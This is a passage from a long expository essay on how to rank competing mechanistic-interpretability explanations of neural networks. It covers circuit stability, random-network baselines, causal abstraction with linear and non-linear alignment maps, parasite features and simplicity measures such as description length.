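| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

In the largest model, two runs on the same kind of prompt gave circuits that shared well under half their connections. The circuits' performance suggests that the model still copies rare and common words by the same method, although comparing only the diagrams might suggest different methods. A circuit from one run was 0.99 to 1.02 times as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own. Adding the connections found only for one band to the common core raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the strict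 core had lost.

Finding no difference is only convincing if the test could have found one, so the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The same search found circuits for the two rules with an overlap of only 0.21, and the components specific to one rule had no effect on the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect two mechanisms when they are this separate.

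Other results are weaker. In the 1.4-billion model, circuits found on common words answered only 72 per cent of rare-word prompts correctly, while circuits found on rare words answered 92 per cent of common-word prompts correctly. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They also ran interchange interventions between bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in value at least 94 per cent of the time. But this figure is for the layer where swaps worked best, which was late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in one case). The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the swap shows that it stores answers in the same form for both bands, but not necessarily that it computes them in the same way.

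Why the circuits vary also matters for ranking. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three explanations: the search is unstable, several minimal circuits do the same job, or the model has several independent pathways. They think their evidence directly supports the first two and is compatible with the third. If the search is unstable, a researcher can run it several times and keep the connections found in most runs. If there are independent pathways, two different circuits can both be correct but incomplete, like the circuits with only A and only B.

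The study examined where a computation happens and did not compare different algorithms for copying, so it leaves open whether a wrong algorithm would also pass the tests in a model of this size. It does show that the testing method can hide the problem. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This raised the common core's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

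### What an untrained network would score

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from that study and collects similar cases in AI. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights using sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction, among other methods. The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well:

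p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means random networks rarely match the real one. With only twenty random networks, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contained that information, but much of it was already in the vectors for individual words, and random layers preserved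 it.

Raw scores aren't enough to rank explanations, because random networks can score highly too. Suppose one explanation scores 98 per cent where random networks score 97, and another scores 90 where random networks score 50. The second has more evidence behind it. The problem is worse when the alignment map, which translates activations into an algorithm's variables, is flexible. With no restrictions on the map, even a random network can get a perfect score.

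Researchers still have to choose the baseline. They can randomise every weight, randomise only one block of layers, or use a copy that has not finished training, and each comparison tests something different. Randomising the whole network is not always appropriate. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Since these networks do compute the gate, an explanation of how they do it may be true. A baseline also cannot rank two explanations that both beat it.

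### Would more tests break the tie?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability may be underdetermined, as some physical theories are, and that a unique explanation may be out of reach without further constraints. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991) that philosophers are too quick to call ties between theories permanent. Two theories are tied only relative to what people can observe at the time and the background assumptions they use to derive predictions. Since both of these change, a new instrument or assumption may later break the tie.

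They also argued that evidence can support a claim that does not predict it. Continental drift implies that regional climates have changed and that old and new rocks are magnetized in different directions. Measurements of rock magnetism supported continental drift, and therefore also supported the claim about climates, which on its own predicts nothing about magnetism.

The part of this reply that depends on new instruments doesn't apply to neural networks, because researchers can already see and change everything in them. They can run any intervention whose result two explanations disagree about, and explanations that agree on every intervention are probably the same explanation in different notation. The point about indirect support does apply, since evidence from other networks can favour one explanation of a given network.

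*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass all of them. The proof covers the case where at least one candidate gets everything exactly right, as in the A OR B example. Most explanations are summaries and are wrong somewhere. The OR/AND explanation, for example, failed some swaps when we required exact outputs. A researcher who kept adding tests and demanded a perfect score would eventually reject everything except a complete record of the calculation. So somebody has to decide which interventions an explanation must get right, and this choice can favour one rival over another.

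Testing every candidate is also impractical. Bayat Makou and colleagues' graph of the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 80,581 connections, and the number of ways to remove some of them has more than 24,000 digits. The *Dead Salmons* paper acknowledges that when redundant pathways are active only in certain contexts, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on underdetermination, worries more about theories nobody has thought of than about ties between known ones. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of their day as well as the theory they accepted. His main examples are Darwin, Galton and Weismann, who each proposed a theory of heredity and overlooked alternatives that later biologists took seriously. He expects that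 today's scientists are missing alternatives too.

Even with full access to a network, an experimenter can only compare the explanations that somebody has proposed. The torus is arguably an example of this limit in interpretability. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic way of choosing which algorithms to test.

For XOR, one can list every candidate explanation of a given kind. The 56 formulas include every way of computing XOR with up to three levels of AND, OR and negation, apart from trivial reorderings. The list excludes "add the inputs, then subtract twice any excess over one" because that rule uses arithmetic. Yet the rule describes the hand-built network exactly, and it passes even the swaps that OR/AND fails when we require exact outputs. It is debatable whether the rule is a better explanation or only the network's own calculation put into words, but a search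 through logical formulas could not have found it. The *Dead Salmons* paper asks researchers to report such a restriction on candidates as an assumption, so that readers do not mistake it for a finding.

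## Which translations between network and algorithm to allow

Researchers who compare explanations have to restrict both the algorithms they consider and the alignment maps that translate activations into an algorithm's variables. The XOR explanations needed only a simple map, such as "OR is true when unit 1 is positive". An algorithm that fails the interchange test with a simple map may pass with a more elaborate one. The researcher's choice of which maps to allow can therefore change which of two explanations scores higher.

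### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction treats the network and the algorithm as the same kind of object, a causal model. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. To intervene, an experimenter replaces one or more rules, in the simplest case with a fixed value, and runs the rest as before. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this holds for every intervention in an agreed set:

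translation of (the network's state after an intervention) = the algorithm's state after the matching intervention

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not specify where in the network each variable is. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version, assigns each variable of the algorithm its own separate group of the network's units and puts any units that correspond to nothing in a leftover group. Each variable's group has a rule that turns its activations into the variable's value.

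*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. For example, the answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair are the same, does the same for the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree.

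One can build a network for this by hand. Its first four units compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with negative results set to zero. On the input 0, 1, 1, 1 their activations are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Units 1 and 2 form the group for "first pair equal", which is true when their activations match. Here the activations differ, so it is false. The activations of units 3 and 4 match, so "second pair equal" is true. The next layer has four units, all in the leftover group.

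Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and other researchers had looked for such groups in a network trained on the task and found none, but they found the algorithm after a rotation. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in space. A rotation keeps the point and chooses new axes, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The experimenter rotates the activations, swaps the coordinate that stands for a variable, rotates back and lets the network continue.

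Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training it so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers then report interchange-intervention accuracy on examples not used in training. Because the search looks for the map that makes the algorithm fit best, a good score partly reflects how much freedom the search had.

An alignment map found in this way has two parts, a reversible recoding of the activations and a grouping of the recoded values into variables. Most of the disagreement is about which recodings to allow. (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes a further limit: in practice researchers may be able to check the match only on states that real inputs produce, which is a weaker condition than constructive abstraction.)

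### One circuit, two sets of variables

A recoding that loses no information can still change which algorithm a network appears to run. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the matching task. It also computes "first pair equal", but its other internal variable is the whole answer, which it calculates directly from all four inputs and then copies to the output.

| First pair equal | Second pair equal | Whole answer |
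|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, each value is 1 exactly when the other two match, so any two values determine the third. On the input 0, 1, 1, 1, the original algorithm has the values (0, 1) for "first pair equal" and "second pair equal". The second circuit has (0, 0) for "first pair equal" and "whole answer". To translate between them, we keep the first value and replace the second with 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. This rule turns (0, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) back into (0, 0).

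The translation also works for swaps. Suppose the source input is 0, 0, 1, 1, whose first pair is equal. In the original algorithm, swapping in "first pair equal" changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the answer becomes 1. For the second circuit, we translate (0, 0) into (0, 1), make the swap to get (1, 1), and translate back, which gives (1, 1) again. The circuit copies its second value to the output, so its answer is also 1. The two agree on every such swap.

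It is hard to believe that the second circuit checks whether the second pair is equal, since it has no variable for that. Overwriting only its value for "first pair equal" would not have changed the answer, because the output does not depend on that value. The translated swap works only because it also changes the value for the whole answer. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, so by their definition the second circuit runs the original algorithm if that class includes this translation.

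### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible recoding is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof covers interventions that use values real inputs can produce, and it needs five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
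- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because different inputs give different activations, the map can recode a layer so that each new coordinate alone identifies the input. A lookup table can then turn that coordinate into the value the algorithm's variable has on that input.

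A swap combines one coordinate from the source input with the rest from the base input, producing combinations that never occur when the network runs normally. The map can translate these combinations back into any activations not already in use, so the proof maps each one to activations from which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

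Such a map must already contain the algorithm's output for every swap. The network contributes little beyond being able to produce each output from some activations, so a perfect score is no evidence that the network runs this algorithm rather than another.

The assumptions can fail. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, ignoring rounding. The hand-built XOR network does not, because its two units have the same activations on input (0, 1) as on (1, 0). No map applied to those units can recover "a and not b", which is true for only one of these inputs. So when a network discards information, some explanations can fail whatever map a researcher uses.

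### What the trained maps could do

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained some. They compared rotations, maps that use individual units, and non-linear maps made from small reversible networks. On the matching task, the rotations' scores fell substantially in the third layer of the trained network, which would suggest that the two equality variables are no longer there in a usable form. The non-linear maps had nearly perfect scores in every layer. The most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

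One algorithm did not fit the network with any kind of map, and its score stayed around 50 per cent. It copies the first object and works out the answer from the copy and the other objects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found signs that the network carries the information, and think that the maps were too small to use it. A map of practical size can therefore do less than the theorem implies.

They also tested language models on indirect object identification, which means working out who receives something. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana.

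The models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. The untrained models cannot do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can. Random weights are very unlikely to contain the algorithm, so the maps must have learned the task themselves.

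Simpler maps worked as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and rotations came close only once the model was fully trained. This trend is better evidence that training built something like the algorithm than any single score, because the eight-layer map's scores did not distinguish the trained model from the untrained one.

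### The older argument about physical objects

Philosophers had met this problem long before, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. A simple answer is that the object's states must map onto the computation's states, so that when the object moves from one state to the next, so does the computation. Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that this answer makes computation trivial. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different states, and if we label them with the successive states of any program, the rock counts as running that program.

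David Chalmers replied that the mapping has to satisfy more conditions. He described a computation's state as a list of separate components. To carry out the computation, an object must have a distinct part for each component, and the causal relations between the parts must match those between the components, even for states the object never enters. The rock fails because its labels cover only its actual history.

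Causal abstraction imposes much the same conditions, since it requires separate variables and matching results under intervention. However, Geiger and colleagues recognise the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. Chalmers's reply depends on the object having parts, but an unrestricted translation can divide a layer into whatever parts the algorithm needs.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that some translation matches to it, because the translation tells us how to control the network as the algorithm predicts. They distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. This is consistent, but the control is strange because, in the theorem's construction, we must work out the algorithm's answer before we can know which activations to set. This notion of implementation also can't help rank explanations, since every candidate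 satisfies it, so the ranking has to come from restrictions on the translations.

### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent variables along directions in activation space, or in planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents. There is good reason to expect this, because each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and so can easily compute how far a point lies along a given direction.

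Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax, among other things. They note that all of these studies assumed linear maps would reveal the variables if they were there. The studies are good evidence that linear variables are common, but they could not have found a variable that only a non-linear map reveals.

There are some counterexamples to the linear hypothesis. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's length, an arrangement researchers call an onion. Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite the circle as evidence against the linear hypothesis, while Geiger and colleagues, who knew of no non-linear variable in a pretrained large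 language model, count it as a linear variable with more than one dimension. Part of this disagreement is about what "linear" means, since a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, but no single coordinate in that plane gives the day.

How a network represents a variable also depends on its design. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works out mathematically how training shapes representations. The learned representations can be close to those of a purely linear network if the units apply a certain smooth function, but very different if the units set negative values to zero, as in the XOR network.

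The linear hypothesis is therefore an empirical claim, and it may hold for only some variables and networks. The usual way to test it requires an alignment map, and choosing the map already assumes an answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of map. In their Pythia experiment, the scores of rotations followed the model's own performance much more closely than those of complex maps. They feel that this favours the linear hypothesis but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task. Without evidence about the particular network, counting only linear maps is a convention.

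### How a linear map can mislead

Even if the linear hypothesis is true, a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose two numbers describe a layer's activation and later layers read only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first number distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output, so they call its direction disconnected. The second could change the output but is 0 on both prompts, so they call its direction dormant.

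An experimenter now runs prompt B and swaps in A's value along the diagonal between the two directions. A's position on the diagonal differs from B's by the vector (1, 1), so the activation becomes:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, which can change the output as if the swap had transferred a variable. But copying A's whole activation into the run gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same.

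Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a language model performing indirect object identification, in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares their figures. Swapping along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole layer scored −8 per cent on the same measure. This comparison is a useful warning but not a complete test, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated with other experiments also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at its location did. Checking that the new activation has a normal size doesn't help much, because a swap never changes the activation by more than the difference between the two original activations.

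Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied that using a disconnected direction is not a fault in itself, because a real variable can lie at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore. Suppose the activation in the example were instead (1, 1) on prompt A and (−1, −1) on prompt B. Later layers would still ignore the first number, but a swap along the same diagonal would turn B's activation into exactly A's, which the network produces normally. The diagonal is misleading in the original network and genuine in this one, and anyone can tell the two cases apart by measuring whether the second number normally varies with the variable.

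Wu and his co-authors also argued that the verdict depends on the definition of causality. The choice of definition depends on the purpose of the explanation, because a normally dormant pathway can help an engineer control a model but plays no part in how the model normally works.

### Parasite features

A direction can be misleading without involving anything dormant. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly ("the key is", "the keys are"). Someone adds a unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along the combined direction then makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender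 to choose between "is" and "are".

They call this a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs into two classes to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Real models have no such added unit, but they often have a direction that happens to separate the inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make the link whenever the classes are tight and far enough apart:

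(margin ÷ spread) > (furthest point + steering threshold) ÷ (separation between classes)

The right-hand side is how much the map must amplify differences between inputs. For example, if the classes are at least 2 apart and changing the output takes a shift of up to 6 along the steering direction, the map must multiply differences by 3. It also multiplies differences within a class. If these are at most 0.1 (the spread), they become shifts of at most 0.3, which must be smaller than the distance between any activation and the point where the output could change (the margin). Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

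They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates. In a Pythia model with about a billion weights, this was enough to find the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, so the result is mainly a warning about the method.

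Their other example is more worrying because the variable is plausible. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with about 99 per cent accuracy. A published benchmark suggests that such a model may have a variable for carrying the one. If we run "27 + 64" and swap in the carry from "18 + 11", where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map found one that passed the test well.

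There are three reasons to think that it is a parasite. First, in the two coordinates, the direction that separates sums with and without a carry is perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer. For subject–verb number, a genuine variable, the two directions could be aligned. Second, removing both coordinates left the model's accuracy at 98.8 per cent. Third, the same signal could be linked to changes in the answer other than ten, which nobody would expect of a carry.

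The removal result is the weakest of the three. Removing random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12 per cent, with a spread of 0.13, so removing the carry coordinates lowered it slightly more. Models can also compensate for missing components, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Together the results are fairly convincing, but they are evidence only against this candidate, and Llama may well have a carry variable elsewhere.

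Calling a feature a parasite also requires judging that its two halves are unrelated in the model. That is easy for gender and verb number, because English grammar does not connect them, but much harder for carrying and the tens digit, which are linked in arithmetic. Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer two signs that directions are independent: they concern unrelated features of the training data, or they do not interact in the model's computation. Neither sign is necessary for independence. The judgement is about the network rather than anyone's preferences, but it relies on background knowledge that a swap score does not contain.

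### Limiting the complexity of the map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues argue that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss non-linear variables, while one who allows any map can match the network to any algorithm. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its score, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

The same dispute had arisen over probes. A powerful probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the network represents. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider the debate unresolved. (Counting bits is also a way to compare the explanations themselves, which raises its own problems.)

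Sun and Toneva use a stricter limit for their own purposes. Their maps between a circuit and its simplified representation must be linear and may not lengthen any vector. Such a limit should block parasite features that depend on amplifying a small difference, but not those that a rotation can produce. It could also exclude a genuine variable that the network stores as a small difference and amplifies later.

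No fact about the network determines how complex the maps may be, so a limit on their number of layers is a convention. In the Pythia experiment, a researcher who allowed eight-layer maps would conclude that the algorithm was present before training, while one who allowed only rotations would conclude that it appeared late. It is therefore sensible to report scores for several limits. If one explanation scores higher than its rival at every limit, the choice of limit doesn't affect their ranking. If the rival scores higher once more complex maps are allowed, the ranking depends on the limit, and the researcher has to defend that choice.

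### Maps that have to work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to restrict translations by what they help us predict. For one network with a fixed list of inputs, they doubt we could ask for more than that the algorithm be an abstraction of the network under some translation. But researchers usually want to know what the network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child can judge pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by an algorithm that compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell up arrows from down arrows, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. The explanation supports this prediction only if the child processes arrows in the same way as faces.

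A map that works like a lookup table gives no reason to expect accurate predictions on new inputs, because it has no entries for them. Geiger and colleagues think that an algorithm helps with prediction when its variables are "native to how the system works", and this is part of their case for linear maps. They cite a study in which variables found by linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might change the currency from dollars to Turkish lira.

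Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own maps. The map for indirect object identification scored badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which is strong evidence that it had learned particular names instead of finding how the model tracks word order. But holding back some examples is not always enough. On the matching task, the maps for untrained networks scored over 80 per cent on inputs they had not seen. The test was not very demanding, because those inputs came from the same source as the training examples.

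Whether a map works on a given set of new inputs is a matter of fact, but somebody has to choose the set. Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals and interests of the people who use them, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between tasks and kinds of system. A map that works for new names, but only in sentences about giving, may be enough for someone studying those sentences, but it would not be for someone who wants to know how the model keeps track of people in a conversation.

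## Ranking by simplicity

If two explanations pass the same tests with the same kinds of alignment map, the usual advice is to prefer the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the most important qualities for choosing between explanations, but they consider it an open question how to measure simplicity in interpretability. Different measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

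### Three measures that can disagree

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, such as the units in a circuit. Conciseness is description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation in a given language. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

One explanation of a network that adds modulo 59 is that it looks up each answer in a stored table. Another is that it adds the two numbers and subtracts 59 if the result is 59 or more.

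| | Parts | Written out in full | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | about 20,500 bits | the rule, plus a loop over all pairs |
| Rule | 2 | a few hundred bits | the rule |

The table is simpler if we count parts, but much longer when written out, because it has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries of about 5.9 bits each. A short program can still print the whole table by applying the rule to every pair, so the two explanations have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, even though looking up an answer and calculating it are very different mechanisms.

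Someone also has to decide what counts as a part. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a count of entities treats an intricate entity and a trivial one alike, which is how a table of 3,481 numbers came out ahead. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem, but no procedure can compute it in general. A researcher can find a short program and still not know whether a shorter one exists. Description length is therefore the measure that people can most often calculate. (Researchers have also measured explanations by how short a proof they make possible.)

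### How many inputs to count

Simplicity can't be the only criterion, because the simplest explanation of any network is no explanation at all. A two-part code measures simplicity and accuracy in the same unit. Suppose we want to send a network's outputs to someone who already has the inputs. We send the explanation first, and then corrections for the outputs it gets wrong:

total bits = length of the explanation + (number of inputs × bits of correction per input)

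In a hypothetical example, explanation A takes 400 bits and leaves 0.1 bit of error per input, while B takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5. If the network answers yes or no, A would be wrong on about 1.3 per cent of inputs and B on about 11 per cent.

| Inputs counted | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 410 | 150 |
| 750 | 475 | 475 |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 5,100 |

B wins below 750 inputs and A wins above. The number of inputs is the researcher's choice, because they can run a network on as many as they like, whereas a biologist with forty fossils has only those forty to count. If the number of inputs grows without limit, only the errors matter, and an exact copy of the network eventually wins. For example, a copy of a network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each takes 80,000 bits to write out but makes no errors, so it beats A after 796,000 inputs.

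Some networks have a natural limit on the number of inputs. The one that adds modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, and at that number A ranks above B, with 748 bits to B's 1,841. But if the explanation should also predict the results of interchange interventions, there are about 12 million pairs of inputs for each place where one can make a swap.

One reasonable choice is the number of inputs people will use the explanation for, which depends on its purpose. A researcher can also report the number of inputs at which the two explanations tie, instead of naming a winner. Anyone can check the claim that A is better above 750 inputs, whatever number they care about.

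### The language matters more when explanations are short

The shortest program for a task may be longer in one programming language than in another. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at in the 1960s, limits the difference. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

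Here K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in U that generates x. The theorem holds because one can write an interpreter in U that runs programs written in V. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. The interpreter's length does not depend on x, and the same argument works with U and V swapped.

A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for an object that takes millions of bits to describe, but it can matter for explanations of networks, which are often short. A change of language can lengthen one explanation by up to c bits and shorten another by up to c, so the theorem guarantees their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2c. If c is 1,000 bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee the order of A and B, whose lengths differ by 300 bits.

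Suppose A is the coset explanation of a permutation network, and B is a rough rule that uses no group theory, the branch of mathematics that includes cosets. Of A's 400 bits, 330 might be needed to define permutations, subgroups and cosets. In a language with group theory built in, A takes 70 bits and B still takes 100. A is now both shorter and more accurate, so it wins for any number of inputs, even for 100 inputs, where B had won easily.

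Even if we count A's definitions in its length, the order depends on which other networks we explain at the same time. If researchers use the same definitions to explain ten networks, each explanation's share of them is 33 bits, and A takes 103 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define conciseness relative to a background theory, which makes this dependence explicit but leaves the choice of theory open.

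The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. "All emeralds are grue" fits every emerald examined so far and is as short as "all emeralds are green", but it predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. The "grue" hypothesis seems more complicated because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But for someone who grew up with "grue" and a companion word, "bleen", the definition of "green" would have to mention the date.

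Goodman's answer was to prefer terms that people have already used in successful predictions. A term's record is a fact about the history of a language. "Coset" has a good record because mathematicians find cosets useful, which doesn't show that a network uses them. Still, some grue-like rivals are easier to rule out for networks than for emeralds. If two explanations disagree only about inputs nobody has tried, a researcher can run the network on those inputs today.

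### Reasons to trust simplicity

One defence of simplicity comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which each explanation starts with a prior probability that evidence then raises or lowers. If an explanation of L bits has a prior proportional to 2^(−L), each extra bit halves its prior, and the explanation with the smallest two-part total is also the most probable one after the evidence. The objection is that this prior assumes the preference for simplicity instead of justifying it. Very long explanations must on the whole have low priors, because there are infinitely many explanations, only finitely many of each length, and the probabilities must add up to 1. But a 400-bit explanation need not be less probable than a 100-bit one.

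Another Bayesian argument needs no such prior. The OR/AND explanation of the hand-built XOR network correctly predicted the results of all sixteen swaps of a unit. A rival with enough adjustable settings could have matched any of the 65,536 possible patterns of sixteen yes/no results. If it spreads its probability evenly over them, it gave the observed pattern a probability of only 1/65,536, so the evidence favours OR/AND by 65,536 to 1. This argument is sound, but it penalises flexibility rather than length. The complete table for addition modulo 59 is long, but its predictions are as definite as the rule's, so the argument does not favour the rule over the table.

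Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered a defence in terms of prediction in *How to Tell When Simpler … Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). A curve with many adjustable parameters can follow the random noise in a set of measurements, and it then predicts new measurements badly. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates predictive accuracy as:

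log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits, and the full formula also divides by the number of measurements. For example, if a line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −50 and a curve with six has one of −47, subtracting the number of parameters gives estimates of −52 and −53, so we should expect the line to predict better.

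This defence depends on noise and limited data. Networks usually give the same activations each time they run on an input, and with a million inputs the penalty for a few extra parameters makes almost no difference. The two XOR algorithms also have no parameters to adjust. The argument does apply to alignment maps, since a rotation of 768 activations has 294,528 adjustable parameters. But researchers can test a map on fresh inputs, which directly measures what Akaike's formula estimates.

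Sober also argued, in *Let's Razor Ockham's Razor* (1990), that simplicity has no general justification and is a good guide only when facts about the subject make it one. Biologists who reconstruct family trees of species, for example, often prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. But Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that if some lineages change much faster than others, this method can settle on the wrong tree however much data biologists collect. The main objection to Sober's view is that it gives no guidance when nobody knows the relevant facts. For networks, we know at least one: they often contain redundant parts, which counts against preferring small circuits. In the example where the output is A OR B and either unit is enough on its own, the smallest circuits were wrong.

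### Whether training prefers simple solutions

A tendency for training to find simple solutions would be the kind of background fact Sober has in mind, and there is some evidence for it. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2019), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported that when they set the weights of small networks at random, easily compressed functions came up far more often than complicated ones. They argued that trained networks inherit this bias.

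However, the bias concerns which function a network computes. Two rival explanations of the same network usually describe the same function computed by different steps, as with the two XOR algorithms, so the result doesn't directly favour either.

There may be a similar bias towards simple mechanisms, but what is simple for a network may not be simple for us. The shortest way to describe addition modulo 59 in English or in program code is probably "add, then subtract 59 if necessary". The networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed in detail put the numbers on circles instead, so a researcher who ranked explanations by description length before looking inside would have put the wrong one first. Circles may well be simple for a machine made of weighted sums, but ranking them that way would require a description language that reflects what is easy for a network to learn, and researchers have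 not agreed on one.

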